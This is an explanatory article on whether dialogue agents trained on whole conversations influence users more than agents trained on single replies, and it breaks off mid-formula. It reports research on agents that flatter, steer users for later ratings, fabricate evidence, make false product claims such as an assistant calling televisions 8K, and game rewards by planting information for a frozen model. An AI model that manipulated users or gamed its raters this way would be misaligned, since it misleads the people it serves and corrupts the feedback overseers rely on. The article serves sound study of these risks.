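# Do dialogue agents trained on whole conversations influence users more than agents trained on single replies?

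## Training on whole conversations and training on single replies

A dialogue agent is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that talks with people in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a neural network that developers train first to continue text and then to answer questions and follow requests. In part of this later training, the model writes text, the text receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. Developers can score single replies or whole conversations, and that choice determines whether an agent's early replies get credit for what the user does afterwards.

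Scoring whole conversations makes it possible to reward good moves that help only later, such as asking a clarifying question. But an agent whose score depends on how the user behaves five messages from now could also learn to change the user. Whether agents trained this way do influence people more is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because "multi-turn training" refers to several quite different set-ups and "influence" covers everything from good advice to deceit.

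### From ratings to behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the basic recipe. Developers first teach a model the question-and-answer format by having it imitate good examples. Then they collect comparisons: people look at two candidate replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. People cannot rate every reply that training will go on to produce, so a second model learns to predict their choices. This is the reward model. It reads a prompt and a reply and returns one number, $r$, and developers fit it so that

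$$P(\text{reply } A \text{ beats reply } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reply that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them, and a reply that scores two points higher should win 88%. These rates depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

In the last step, the agent samples replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make higher-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and an agent trained too heavily to raise its scores ends up exploiting the reward model's errors.

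*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method OpenAI used to train InstructGPT and later followed for ChatGPT. The model received a random customer prompt, gave one response and got one reward, and then the episode ended. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where each pull is a separate game.

### The two objectives

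Let $h$ be the history, meaning everything said so far up to and including the user's latest message. Let $y$ be the agent's reply, and $\pi$ its policy, the rule that gives each possible reply its probability. Reply training maximizes

$$J_{\text{reply}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\,r(h,y)\,\big].$$

In words: draw a history from a fixed collection $\mathcal{D}$, let the agent answer once, score the answer, stop. (Both formulas here leave out the penalty for straying.)

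A reply-trained agent can still handle long conversations. The history it replies to may contain many messages, and developers commonly split one recorded conversation into several training prompts, one per turn. But the agent never gets credit for anything that happens after its reply. If the record includes the user's next message, the user was responding to the reply in the record, which someone else wrote.

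Trajectory training (a trajectory is a conversation from start to finish) maximizes

$$J_{\text{traj}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(h_t,y_t)\Big],\qquad y_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t),\quad x_{t+1}\sim U(\cdot\mid h_t,y_t).$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the user's next message, $U$ describes how the user responds, and $T$ is the number of turns. The sum is the return. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward five turns away has 59% of the weight of an immediate one. At $\gamma=0$, only the reward for the current reply counts. The reward horizon is the number of later turns whose rewards enter the credit for a reply. Some designs replace the turn-by-turn rewards with a single score at the end of the conversation, which serves as the credit for every reply.

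Descriptions of single-reply training often state that $\gamma=1$, meaning that future rewards are not discounted. As Lambert explains, the steps in this case are tokens (word fragments) inside one reply, so every token gets the reply's score. That score doesn't include later turns of the conversation, even though $\gamma=1$ can look like an endless horizon.

The horizon can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a user writes, "My program is slow, fix it." The agent can guess at the cause, which earns 6 points now and 5 on the next turn, when the guess proves half right. Or it can ask which part is slow, which earns 4 now and 9 on the next turn. Reply training favours the guess, 6 to 4, while trajectory training with $\gamma=1$ favours the question, 13 to 11. The two options break even at $\gamma=0.5$. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello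 and colleagues (2024) use the clarifying question to argue for feedback on full conversations, because a rater who sees only the question cannot tell whether it was a good move. That depends on how the user answers and what the agent does with the answer.

The same scores could come from a different conversation, in which the agent says that this is a notoriously hard problem and most people never solve it, instead of asking which part is slow. The user, a little discouraged, gives 4 points. On the next turn the agent offers an ordinary fix, and the user, who now expects little, gives 9. The return is again 13, so the formula doesn't distinguish a reply that brought out information from one that lowered the user's standards.

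In trajectory training, the user becomes part of the environment. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) formally treats the user as the environment's transition function, which determines what situation follows from the agent's action. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also includes a hidden state that represents the user's goals, the progress of the task and the state of the discussion, and changes with each reply. The user's patience, trust in the agent and opinion of the topic belong in that state too, because they affect the next message and the next rating. The agent helps produce the user's state in trajectory training, whereas in reply training that state comes from the recorded conversation.

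*MIMESIS* (2026) is a current example of how training can credit early replies for a conversation's outcome. For each task, the agent holds a group of complete conversations with a simulated user. The algorithm compares each conversation's task reward with those of the others in its group and makes the agent's replies in that conversation more or less likely accordingly. The user's messages stay in the history, but the agent isn't trained to write them. They still affect how the conversation ends, and therefore which of the agent's replies become more likely.

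Trajectory training was meant to help agents plan. Lang and colleagues give the example of a seller whose opening price is too high. The price may look like a mistake, but it can be part of a strategy for a better sale. This example is closer to influence than they suggest, because the strategy depends on changing how the buyer responds.

### Four features that change together

When researchers switch from training agents on single replies to training them on whole conversations, they tend to change other things too, so the two kinds of agent usually differ in more than reward horizon.

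| Feature | Common in reply training | Common in trajectory training | How it could affect influence by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward horizon | The current reply | All later turns | Early replies earn credit for a changed user |
| What earns reward | A preference score for one reply | Task success, average rating, retention | Some rewards depend on the user's mood, others do not |
| Who wrote the history | Another model, or an older version | The agent itself | The agent does or does not meet the results of its own behaviour |
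| Who plays the user | Real people, in recordings | A language model | A simulated user may be easier to sway than a person, or sway differently |

An agent's incentive to influence the user depends partly on its reward. If it is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests, charming the user doesn't help. If it is rewarded for the user's rating, the user's mood affects its score. Retention, meaning whether the user keeps talking or comes back tomorrow, depends on the user even more. All three rewards fit the trajectory objective. *MIMESIS* uses task rewards, while *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains assistants on the average rating across a conversation's turns. The latter varies both the simulator and the source of the ratings, but all its agents train on whole conversations, so it does not test the effect of the horizon.

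Who wrote the conversation history matters because an agent's own conversations may differ from its training data. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem, known as covariate shift. Reply training on recorded dialogues teaches the agent to write a good reply after another model's earlier replies, but in use the agent has to continue from its own. Small oddities in its second reply affect the third, and by the fifth the conversation may be unlike any in its training data. An agent could become more compliant late in a conversation for this reason alone, even if training never rewarded compliance. The paper's remedy is to have the current agent generate new conversations at each round of training, which changes the history's author and, in this method, the horizon as well.

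Live conversations with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly train agents with a user simulator, a language model that plays the human side. The simplest simulator is an ordinary chatbot instructed to act like a user, while more elaborate ones learn from messages that real people wrote. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. It found that the simulators were too cooperative and too uniform in style, showed too little realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback than the people did. An agent trained with such simulators may learn that any approach works, and may not learn which approaches work on people. Suh and colleagues found that role-playing simulators almost never end a conversation on their own, so they can't teach an agent what keeps a person from leaving.

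The same paper contains a direct comparison of the two kinds of training, and it shows how hard it is to hold everything else still. Suh and colleagues used the same starting model, judges, scoring rubric and learning algorithm throughout. But the reply-trained agent learned from recorded conversations, with real people on one side and an older model such as GPT-3.5 on the other. The trajectory-trained agents wrote their own side of each conversation while a simulator wrote the user's. So the horizon changed, and with it the history's author and the user. The judges also scored one reply in the first case and a full conversation in the second. On a benchmark of real user requests, trajectory training came out behind or level depending on which simulator had played the user, which suggests that the choice of simulator can matter as much as the choice of objective. (None of this is a flaw in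 the paper, whose main experiment varies only the simulator and isolates that effect properly.)

Suppose one agent changes users' opinions by 3 points more than another, and the two differ in horizon, history and user. The 3-point difference combines the effects of all three features and any interactions between them. The horizon might account for all of the difference or none of it. It might even have the opposite effect, masked by the larger effect of an easily persuaded simulated user. A larger sample would make the estimate of the total difference more precise but wouldn't separate these effects.

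A matched comparison would use two agents that differ only in their training horizon. Both start as copies of one model and talk to the same simulator, and the same reward model scores every reply. The first copy trains with $\gamma=0$, so each reply earns only its own score. The second trains with $\gamma=1$, so each reply also earns the scores of later replies in the conversation. Both agents write their own histories and face the same kind of user. Their conversations will diverge during training, but this divergence counts as part of the horizon's effect because the horizon causes it.

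This design needs a sensible score for every turn, and the objection of Lang and colleagues applies here. A rating of a full conversation doesn't naturally provide a score for, say, its second reply. An experimenter who trains one agent on whole-conversation ratings and the other on single-reply ratings has also changed what earns reward.

Commercial systems are harder to classify. According to Lambert, the leading models go through many rounds of training with several methods, and their developers have not published full details. Outsiders usually cannot tell how long a chatbot's reward horizon was in training, or whether it was trained on only one kind of objective.

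### Influence, persuasion, drift and steering

Comparing two agents requires an outcome to measure, even when the agents are perfectly matched. In the widest sense, influence is any change, good or bad, that an agent's behaviour causes in a user's beliefs, preferences, choices or ratings.

*FIGS*, a benchmark of sycophancy (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), uses an example that can illustrate all the terms here. A team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects the delay was deliberate, and asks an agent to draft a complaint. Suppose the agent writes one and says that workload records would strengthen it. The lead looks up the records, finds that the colleague was covering for two absent people, and writes back, "Never mind, I'm not sending this." The agent has influenced the lead's choice, and most people would say for the better.

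That definition counts only changes the agent causes, and the lead might have cooled off by morning anyway. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn against using a person's initial state as the baseline, because people change without being manipulated and many of those changes are good for them. The proper baseline is what the person would have thought or done without the agent's behaviour. Nobody can observe that for one individual, so experiments on influence need a comparison group.

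Persuasion is narrower than influence. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) defines it as an intentional effort to change someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication that appeals to the person's decision-making. Suppose a team lead plans to send HR a complaint tonight about a colleague's late delivery. The agent says, "Wait until you've spoken to him. One late delivery doesn't show intent, and HR will ask what does," and the lead agrees to wait. This is rational persuasion because the agent gives its reasons openly and the lead can check them. If the agent had invented a company rule against evening complaints, the lead might also have waited, but the agent would have used deception, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats as a special case of manipulation. The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. Carroll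 and colleagues propose covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, as one marker, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about where legitimate influence ends.

In sycophancy drift, the agent moves towards the user, agreeing or flattering more as the conversation goes on. At first the agent tells the lead that a missed deadline does not establish intent. The lead replies, "I need you to take my side," and offers no new facts. By the fourth reply the agent is calling the delay deliberate. If the lead had produced a verified message in which the colleague admitted to sabotage, the agent would have been right to change its position, and Pulipaka and colleagues would count refusing to change as the failure. Sympathy is separate from drift, since an agent can acknowledge the lead's frustration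 in every reply and still decline to accuse anyone.

Telling drift from honest agreement therefore requires either some knowledge of what is true or a second conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses a second conversation: a simulated user argues one side of a contested claim for five turns, and in another run a simulated user argues the opposite side. In one transcript about abortion law, the agent, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, begins with the public-health data and by the fourth turn says, "I'll stop playing devil's advocate." That could be the model's settled view, but if the agent also ends up agreeing with the user who argues the opposite side, it is mirroring.

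Drift occurs in the agent's text, and it influences the user only if it changes what the user thinks or does, for example by making the lead more certain of the colleague's guilt. A benchmark that measures drift with simulated users therefore doesn't measure influence on real people. Drift also doesn't require a long reward horizon. If raters like agreement, training on single replies will reinforce it, because each reply that agrees is rewarded immediately.

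Learned steering is influence that training reinforced because changing the user led to more reward, whether or not the user benefited. Suppose a team lead asks an agent for a draft, and the agent begins its reply, "Most managers would have missed this pattern. You didn't." The lead answers, "Thanks, finally someone gets it," and rates the next four replies generously, though they are no better than usual. If training reinforced the opening line because of those later ratings, the agent has learned to steer. A tutor would also be steering if it learned to make students practise because students who practised scored higher on the final test, though few people would object.

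The dialogue alone cannot establish any of this, because agents can produce that same flattering line for different reasons, and the users could be equally flattered in every case. One agent may have copied it from human writing, which Carroll and colleagues point out contains plenty of manipulation. Another may have learned it from reply training in which the rater was also the user, so the compliment raised the score of the reply that contained it. That agent learned to steer users, but with a horizon of a single reply. A third may have learned that flattered users stay generous for the rest of the conversation, and only this agent needed trajectory training.

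*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction for systems that choose what people watch and read. Any such system influences its users through what it shows them, but optimizing over a long horizon adds a direct incentive to shift their preferences. A learner may not act on that incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) explains that an incentive can be present in a task but hidden from a learner with a short horizon, or open to the learner but not pursued because the behaviour is too hard to learn. Evidence that users changed therefore doesn't establish that training selected for the change. To show that, an experimenter has to train again with the later rewards removed and see whether the flattery fades.

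## What theory predicts about reward horizon and influence

Removing later rewards from training might reduce the flattery or make it worse. A longer reward horizon strengthens the agent's incentive to change users in ways that slightly lower its reward now but raise it later. It also weakens the incentive to change them in ways that raise reward immediately but lower it later. Which effect is larger depends on how users react, so we can't tell from theory alone which kind of training produces more influence.

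### A two-turn example

Suppose a user shows an agent a business plan and asks for its opinion. The conversation lasts two turns, and the user rates each reply from 0 to 1.

The agent can give a plain answer that lists the plan's strengths and weaknesses, in which case the user rates both this reply and the next one 0.70. Or the agent can steer the user by adding that founders are poor judges of their own plans and do better when they rely on advice like this. The user finds that a little condescending and rates the reply 0.65, but now trusts the agent more and rates its next, ordinary reply 0.85. Or the agent can flatter the user by saying "This is brilliant." The user rates that reply 0.80, but then a friend points out the hole in the plan, and the user rates the next reply 0.50.

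With a discount factor of $\gamma$ on the second rating, the returns are

$$\text{plain: } 0.70+0.70\gamma,\qquad \text{steering: } 0.65+0.85\gamma,\qquad \text{flattery: } 0.80+0.50\gamma.$$

Steering yields 0.05 less reward than the plain answer now but 0.15 more later, so it scores higher when $\gamma$ exceeds 1/3. Flattery yields 0.10 more now but 0.20 less later, so it beats the plain answer only when $\gamma$ is below 1/2.

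| $\gamma$ | Plain | Steering | Flattery | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 | Flattery |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Flattery |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.075 | 1.05 | Steering |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.30 | Steering |

When the agent can choose among all three, the plain answer never has the highest return. Flattery has it up to $\gamma=3/7$ (about 0.43), and steering has it above that. An experimenter who measured only flattery would see it disappear as the horizon grew, and could easily miss that steering had replaced it.

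These numbers are invented, and different users would give different ones. If no friend ever spots the hole and the user gives 0.80 again, flattery earns the most reward at every discount factor. If the condescending remark earns no extra trust, steering never increases the agent's total reward.

### How a longer horizon can reward changing the user

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model a person has a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things. The system's actions can change $\theta$. If the person gives feedback as the interaction goes along, then training maximizes

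$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $s_t$ the situation, $a_t$ the system's action, and $R_{\theta_t}$ the evaluation of the person as he or she is at step $t$.

The main example is a man called Bob, whom a system can either show conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so at any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him. The objective is just the sum of Bob's own ratings and doesn't directly reward spreading conspiracy theories, but Bob gives more high ratings once he believes them.

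Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose a person has two possible states, one particular action moves the person permanently from the first to the second, and chance plays no part. If the long-run average reward after the move can be higher than the best average without it, then every optimal policy makes the move when the horizon is long enough. This is because the agent loses reward once but gains it on every later turn. With no discounting, a change that loses $c$ and then gains $g$ per turn gives a net gain after more than $c/g$ turns. If the steering reply in the business-plan example had gained only 0.04 per later turn, it would have needed two later turns to make up its initial loss of 0.05.

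A longer horizon also lets an agent try strategies that take several messages. Persuading someone may take four messages, and an agent whose training episodes end after one reply can never complete that plan and be rewarded for it.

Training may not find the optimal policy. The argument also assumes that the change in the user lasts. If extra trust wears off after a turn or two, it may never bring in enough reward to make up for the reward given up to build it, however long the conversation runs.

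Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove the other half of the argument, that cutting the horizon to one step removes the incentive to control later states. In their diagram, an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control the user's future state if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that state, to a reward it is trained on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state. If training counts only the current reward, no path through a later state reaches a reward the agent is trained on, so the agent gains nothing in training from making the user more trusting five turns later.

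The agent's incentive to influence users also depends on who gives the ratings. Often outsiders rate recorded conversations, so the agent's direct incentive is to impress them, and changing the user helps only if the user's later messages make the conversation look better. Developers also tend to learn a reward model first and then hold it fixed, which removes the direct gain from shifting the user's tastes. But a fixed reward model can cause another problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with an imagined therapy chatbot. Its reward model is fitted to one client, Charlie, at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. Trained over many turns against that model, the chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

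### How a shorter horizon can reward flattery

A longer horizon may also reduce manipulation, and clickbait is the standard example. A misleading headline earns a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later. Training a recommender on the next click rewards it for showing such headlines, while training it on months of reading may teach it to avoid them. According to Carroll and colleagues, the clickbait problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

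Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the same case about conversation in *Position*, a paper on chatbots and well-being. They argue that training on raters' immediate preferences works when success is visible at once, as with code that runs, but works badly for advice about relationships or hard decisions, where the welcome answer and the useful one often differ. Raters reward validation and reassurance immediately, while regret or dependence appears after they have given their ratings. Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer an optional mode trained and evaluated on delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards the user's goals, and to judge whole trajectories instead of single turns.

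That is a call for horizons much longer than those of most trajectory training. A conversation might last ten turns, but the harms that worry Anderson and colleagues appear over days or weeks, when the user has quit the job or sent the angry letter. In the two-turn example, flattery was the worse choice at high $\gamma$ only because the friend spoke up before the second rating. If the friend speaks up a week later, the conversation used for training contains no sign of the harm, and flattery can earn high ratings on every turn. Conversation-level training could then combine the faults of both kinds of training, because its horizon would be long enough to reward steering but too short to punish flattery.

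Their proposal also changes what earns reward, by measuring regret instead of satisfaction. An agent with a month-long horizon that is rewarded for satisfaction could still learn to keep people happily dependent. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that delayed outcomes are sparse and hard to observe, so training tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) found in simulated dialogues that optimizing a mixture of turn-by-turn signals raised predicted long-term retention more than twice as much as optimizing that prediction directly. Rewarding user agreement alone achieved 95% of the mixture's gain. A developer trying to train for long-term outcomes could therefore end up rewarding agreement.

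Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon can't reliably remove every incentive to influence. They describe a recommender for which a longer horizon removes the incentive to use clickbait but creates one to addict users, much as steering replaced flattery above. Even for a single kind of influence, the incentive may not steadily rise or fall as the horizon lengthens. In one of their constructed examples, influence is the best policy at horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not at shorter or longer ones, because the changed person's rewards start high and then decline. An experiment that compared only horizons of 1 and 20 in that example would miss the influence.

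### What reply training leaves in place

Training on single replies still rewards flattery that raises the rating of the reply containing it. Farquhar and colleagues say one-step training doesn't solve this kind of sycophancy, and they recommend combining it with better supervision of individual replies.

The rating of a single reply can also depend on what the rater expects to happen later. Someone who rates a shopping recommendation is partly predicting whether the purchase will turn out well, and the recommendation shapes that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small language models acting as shopping assistants. A simulated customer, played by a larger model, asked about products, chose one or none, and rated the service. The researchers separately scored the customer's actual outcome, giving −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying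 nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price. As training on the immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the outcome score fell below zero. In one exchange, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

Liang and colleagues then showed the rater a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for the rating. With this change, satisfaction and the real score rose together. Exaggerating no longer raised the assistant's ratings, because its sales talk could not influence the rater's forecast.

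*MONA* gives evidence that scoring a single action by its outcome can bring back the multi-step reward gaming that one-step training prevents. Its method trains an agent on one step at a time and relies on an overseer to judge, in advance, whether an action looks useful for later steps. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues instead let a frozen model finish the task and used its final score as the approval for the agent's action. The agent learned to plant information that the frozen model would exploit, and the reward gaming returned because the agent's reward again depended on later steps.

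The two groups recommend opposite things. Liang and colleagues want raters to see the consequences of a reply, so that the agent can't mislead them about what will follow. Farquhar and colleagues want to keep consequences out of the reward, because otherwise an agent can learn plans that no overseer understands. The groups are worried about different systems. *MONA* is meant for future agents far more capable than humans, and its designers advise against using it on current ones, whereas the shopping assistants went wrong with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are small even for 2025. For the chatbots people use today, misleading a rater within one reply looks like the more immediate problem.

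Repeated retraining is a third way that later turns can affect an agent trained on single replies. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict, from the history and one candidate reply, how long the user will keep talking. The agent always sends the reply with the highest prediction, and each month the developer retrains the predictor on the new conversations. The predictor learns how conversations continue when this same agent writes the later replies, so each round improves the agent's choices in light of its own future behaviour, even though each decision still concerns a single reply. This is policy iteration, a textbook method for long-horizon problems. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found. They add that real predictions are noisy and that users change between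 rounds, so nobody knows how close deployed systems come to that policy.

Selection among agents can have a similar effect even when no reward refers to the future. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* demonstrates this in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earns a full point more in the next one. An agent with a discount factor of $\gamma=0$ should always defect, and with a standard learning algorithm it nearly always did. The experimenters then trained many such agents side by side and periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Agents that happened to cooperate tended to do well because they were usually playing against their own earlier cooperation, and copying spread their behavior. In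 large populations cooperation often took over, even though every agent was still trained with $\gamma=0$.

In another test, the experimenters used a different learning algorithm without copying and again set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. In three of five runs, the agent settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its current move usually matched its last one, so it credited cooperation with rewards that its earlier cooperation had earned. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent.

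A company runs a selection loop of this kind if it trains several versions of a chatbot on single replies, releases them all and builds on the one whose users come back most often. It is unclear how strong the effect would be, because a company compares a handful of versions a few times a year, while the experiments copied agents far more often. But small-scale selection could still spoil a matched comparison, for example if a researcher trained twenty agents on single replies and kept the one that scored best over whole conversations.

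### Influence that needs no incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more selective fix than a short horizon. They call part of the environment delicate if designers can't easily say what it should be like and an agent could easily do damage by trying to change it. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Their agent still plans ahead, but training computes its future rewards using the preferences the user would have had if the agent had taken some default action. The agent can respond to the user's preferences but gains no reward by shifting them.

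In the business plan example, with the plain answer as the default, this approach would score the second reply as if the user had heard the plain answer first, so every second rating becomes 0.70. Steering now scores $0.65+0.70\gamma$, which is below the plain answer at every discount factor, as intended. Flattery scores $0.80+0.70\gamma$, which is always the highest, because removing the rating gains from a changed user, such as the extra trust, also removes the losses, such as those from the friend's discovery.

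Users can also change when the agent gains nothing from changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method in a simulated news recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' interests but didn't stop it, and accuracy fell only a little. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

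Conversation may work the same way. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who becomes convinced of something false while talking to a bot that only agrees with the last thing she said. The user is uncertain about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In each round she states an opinion at random, weighted by her current belief, so if she is 60% confident that vaccines are safe, she says "safe" 60% of the time. The bot sees two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5, and reports one. An impartial bot picks at random and reports honestly. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will most increase her belief in the opinion she just stated, and makes it up if necessary. The user assumes the bot is impartial and updates her belief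 by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief given new evidence.

Each report multiplies the user's odds by 3/2 in one direction or the other. To reach 99% confidence in the false answer, she has to hear twelve more reports for it than against it, since the odds must pass 99 and $1.5^{11}\approx86$, while $1.5^{12}\approx130$. That almost never happens in 100 rounds with an honest bot, but with a sycophantic one, a chance remark is enough to start her moving toward that confidence. She says "dangerous", hears support for it, and becomes 60% confident, which makes her more likely to say "dangerous" again and hear more support.

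Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each level of sycophancy. Users reached false certainty significantly more often with a bot that was sycophantic in 10% of its replies than with an honest bot, and half of them did when every reply was sycophantic. A bot that made up random evidence, unrelated to what the user had said, misled fewer users at every level, so some of the harm came from the agreement itself.

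Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. A bot that could report only true evidence still misled some users by choosing which truths to mention. Users who knew that the bot might be sycophantic, and estimated how much from its replies, were misled much less often. But a bot that was sycophantic in 10–50% of its replies still misled them more often than an honest bot did. Above 50%, they noticed the sycophancy more easily and were misled less often. The sycophantic bot limited to true evidence misled these wary users more than the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to spot.

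The bot in this model follows a fixed policy that looks only one reply ahead and has no goal for what the user should believe. Training on single replies can produce this kind of policy, so a large change in users' beliefs over a long conversation doesn't show that an agent had a long reward horizon. The model also doesn't show how large the effect would be in real people, because the simulated user hears about the question only from the bot, and not from books, friends or a doctor.

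Chandra and colleagues didn't train the bot, so their model can't show what a longer horizon would add. That would again depend on the user's reactions. Their user never discovers that she was wrong, so she would have no reason to rate the bot lower in round 80 for what it told her in round 5. Trajectory training on her ratings would therefore give the bot no incentive to stop agreeing with her.

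## Comparisons of the two kinds of training on helpfulness

Researchers developed trajectory training to make agents more helpful, so most direct comparisons with reply training have measured helpfulness. Trajectory training often produces more helpful agents, but its advantage depends heavily on who plays the user and who wrote the conversation history. In one experiment, trajectory training helped even though the user could not react to the agent, so its benefits don't always come from changing the user.

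### Preferences between whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues introduced multi-turn preference optimization, or MTPO, for situations where a judge can tell which of two conversations is better but has no natural score for either. The method looks for a policy whose conversations lose to no other policy's more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Each round of training has four steps:

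1. The current agent holds two conversations with a simulated partner, both from the same starting prompt.
2. A preference model reads the two finished conversations and estimates the probability that a judge would prefer the first.
3. A value model estimates, at each turn, how well the conversation was likely to end.
4. The algorithm makes replies more likely if they led to a better ending than the value model expected, with a penalty for moving far from a reference model.

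In the idealized version, which comes with a proof that it converges, the new probability of a reply $y$ after history $h$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid h)\;\propto\;\mu(y\mid h)^{\alpha\eta}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta Q(h,y)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the reference model, $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty and $\eta$ the learning rate. $Q$ is the chance that a conversation continuing from this reply will beat another of the agent's own conversations, minus the penalty. If two replies have $Q$ values of 0.6 and 0.4, then with $\eta=1$ and no penalty, the update multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22.

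Shani and colleagues tested MTPO in a setting called Education Dialogue. The agent is a teacher who has to teach a topic such as the periodic table to a student who prefers, say, class discussion to lectures. The teacher isn't told the student's preference and has to find it out. Small language models play both parts, and Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preference data for training.

For comparison, the researchers trained two kinds of single-turn teacher. For the first, a judge saw two candidate replies at the same point in a lesson and picked the one that seemed better for the whole lesson. For the second, the judge picked after both versions of the lesson had run to the end. The second kind isn't strictly trained on single replies, since its replies earn credit for later turns.

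The comparison that best isolates the effect of training on whole conversations uses standard RLHF for both agents, without MTPO's preference game. With Gemini Ultra as judge, the teacher trained on whole conversations beat the first single-turn teacher in 55% of comparisons when both had 770 million parameters, and in 82% when both had 3 billion. The best version of MTPO won 72% at the smaller size and at least 93% at the larger, but MTPO also changes the training objective. The judging also suited the teachers trained on whole conversations, because Gemini Ultra compared finished lessons using the same criteria that had produced those teachers' training data.

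A smaller judge model compared all the teachers. The trajectory-trained teacher won 59% of the time against the single-turn teacher whose training data took the lessons' endings into account, and 60% against the other single-turn teacher. The two single-turn teachers were about even, so taking the endings into account made almost no difference. Shani and colleagues suggest that estimates based on the endings go out of date, because they describe how an earlier version of the teacher would have finished the lesson. Some of the advantage of trajectory training may therefore come from keeping the training signal current rather than from the longer horizon.

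Their other experiment comes closer to testing influence. A simulated car dealer tries to get the highest price out of a simulated customer, so it has a direct reason to make the customer willing to pay more. A dealer trained with MTPO, which uses only comparisons of which of two sales was better, earned an average reward of 57.1, against 58.4 for a dealer trained on the prices. But every dealer in the experiment was trained on whole conversations, so the results can't show whether this led to higher prices than training on single replies would have.

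### Separating the horizon from the history

MTPO needs a value model as well as the agent, and that takes a lot of memory. Gao and colleagues avoid it by comparing two futures that branch from the same point. Their method, REFUEL, works as follows:

1. The agent talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. There it writes two different replies, and each version of the conversation continues to its end.
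3. A reward model scores both finished conversations, giving $R$ and $R'$.
4. The algorithm adjusts the agent so that its preference between the two replies shifts in proportion to the difference in score.

As a formula, the fourth step is a regression that aims for

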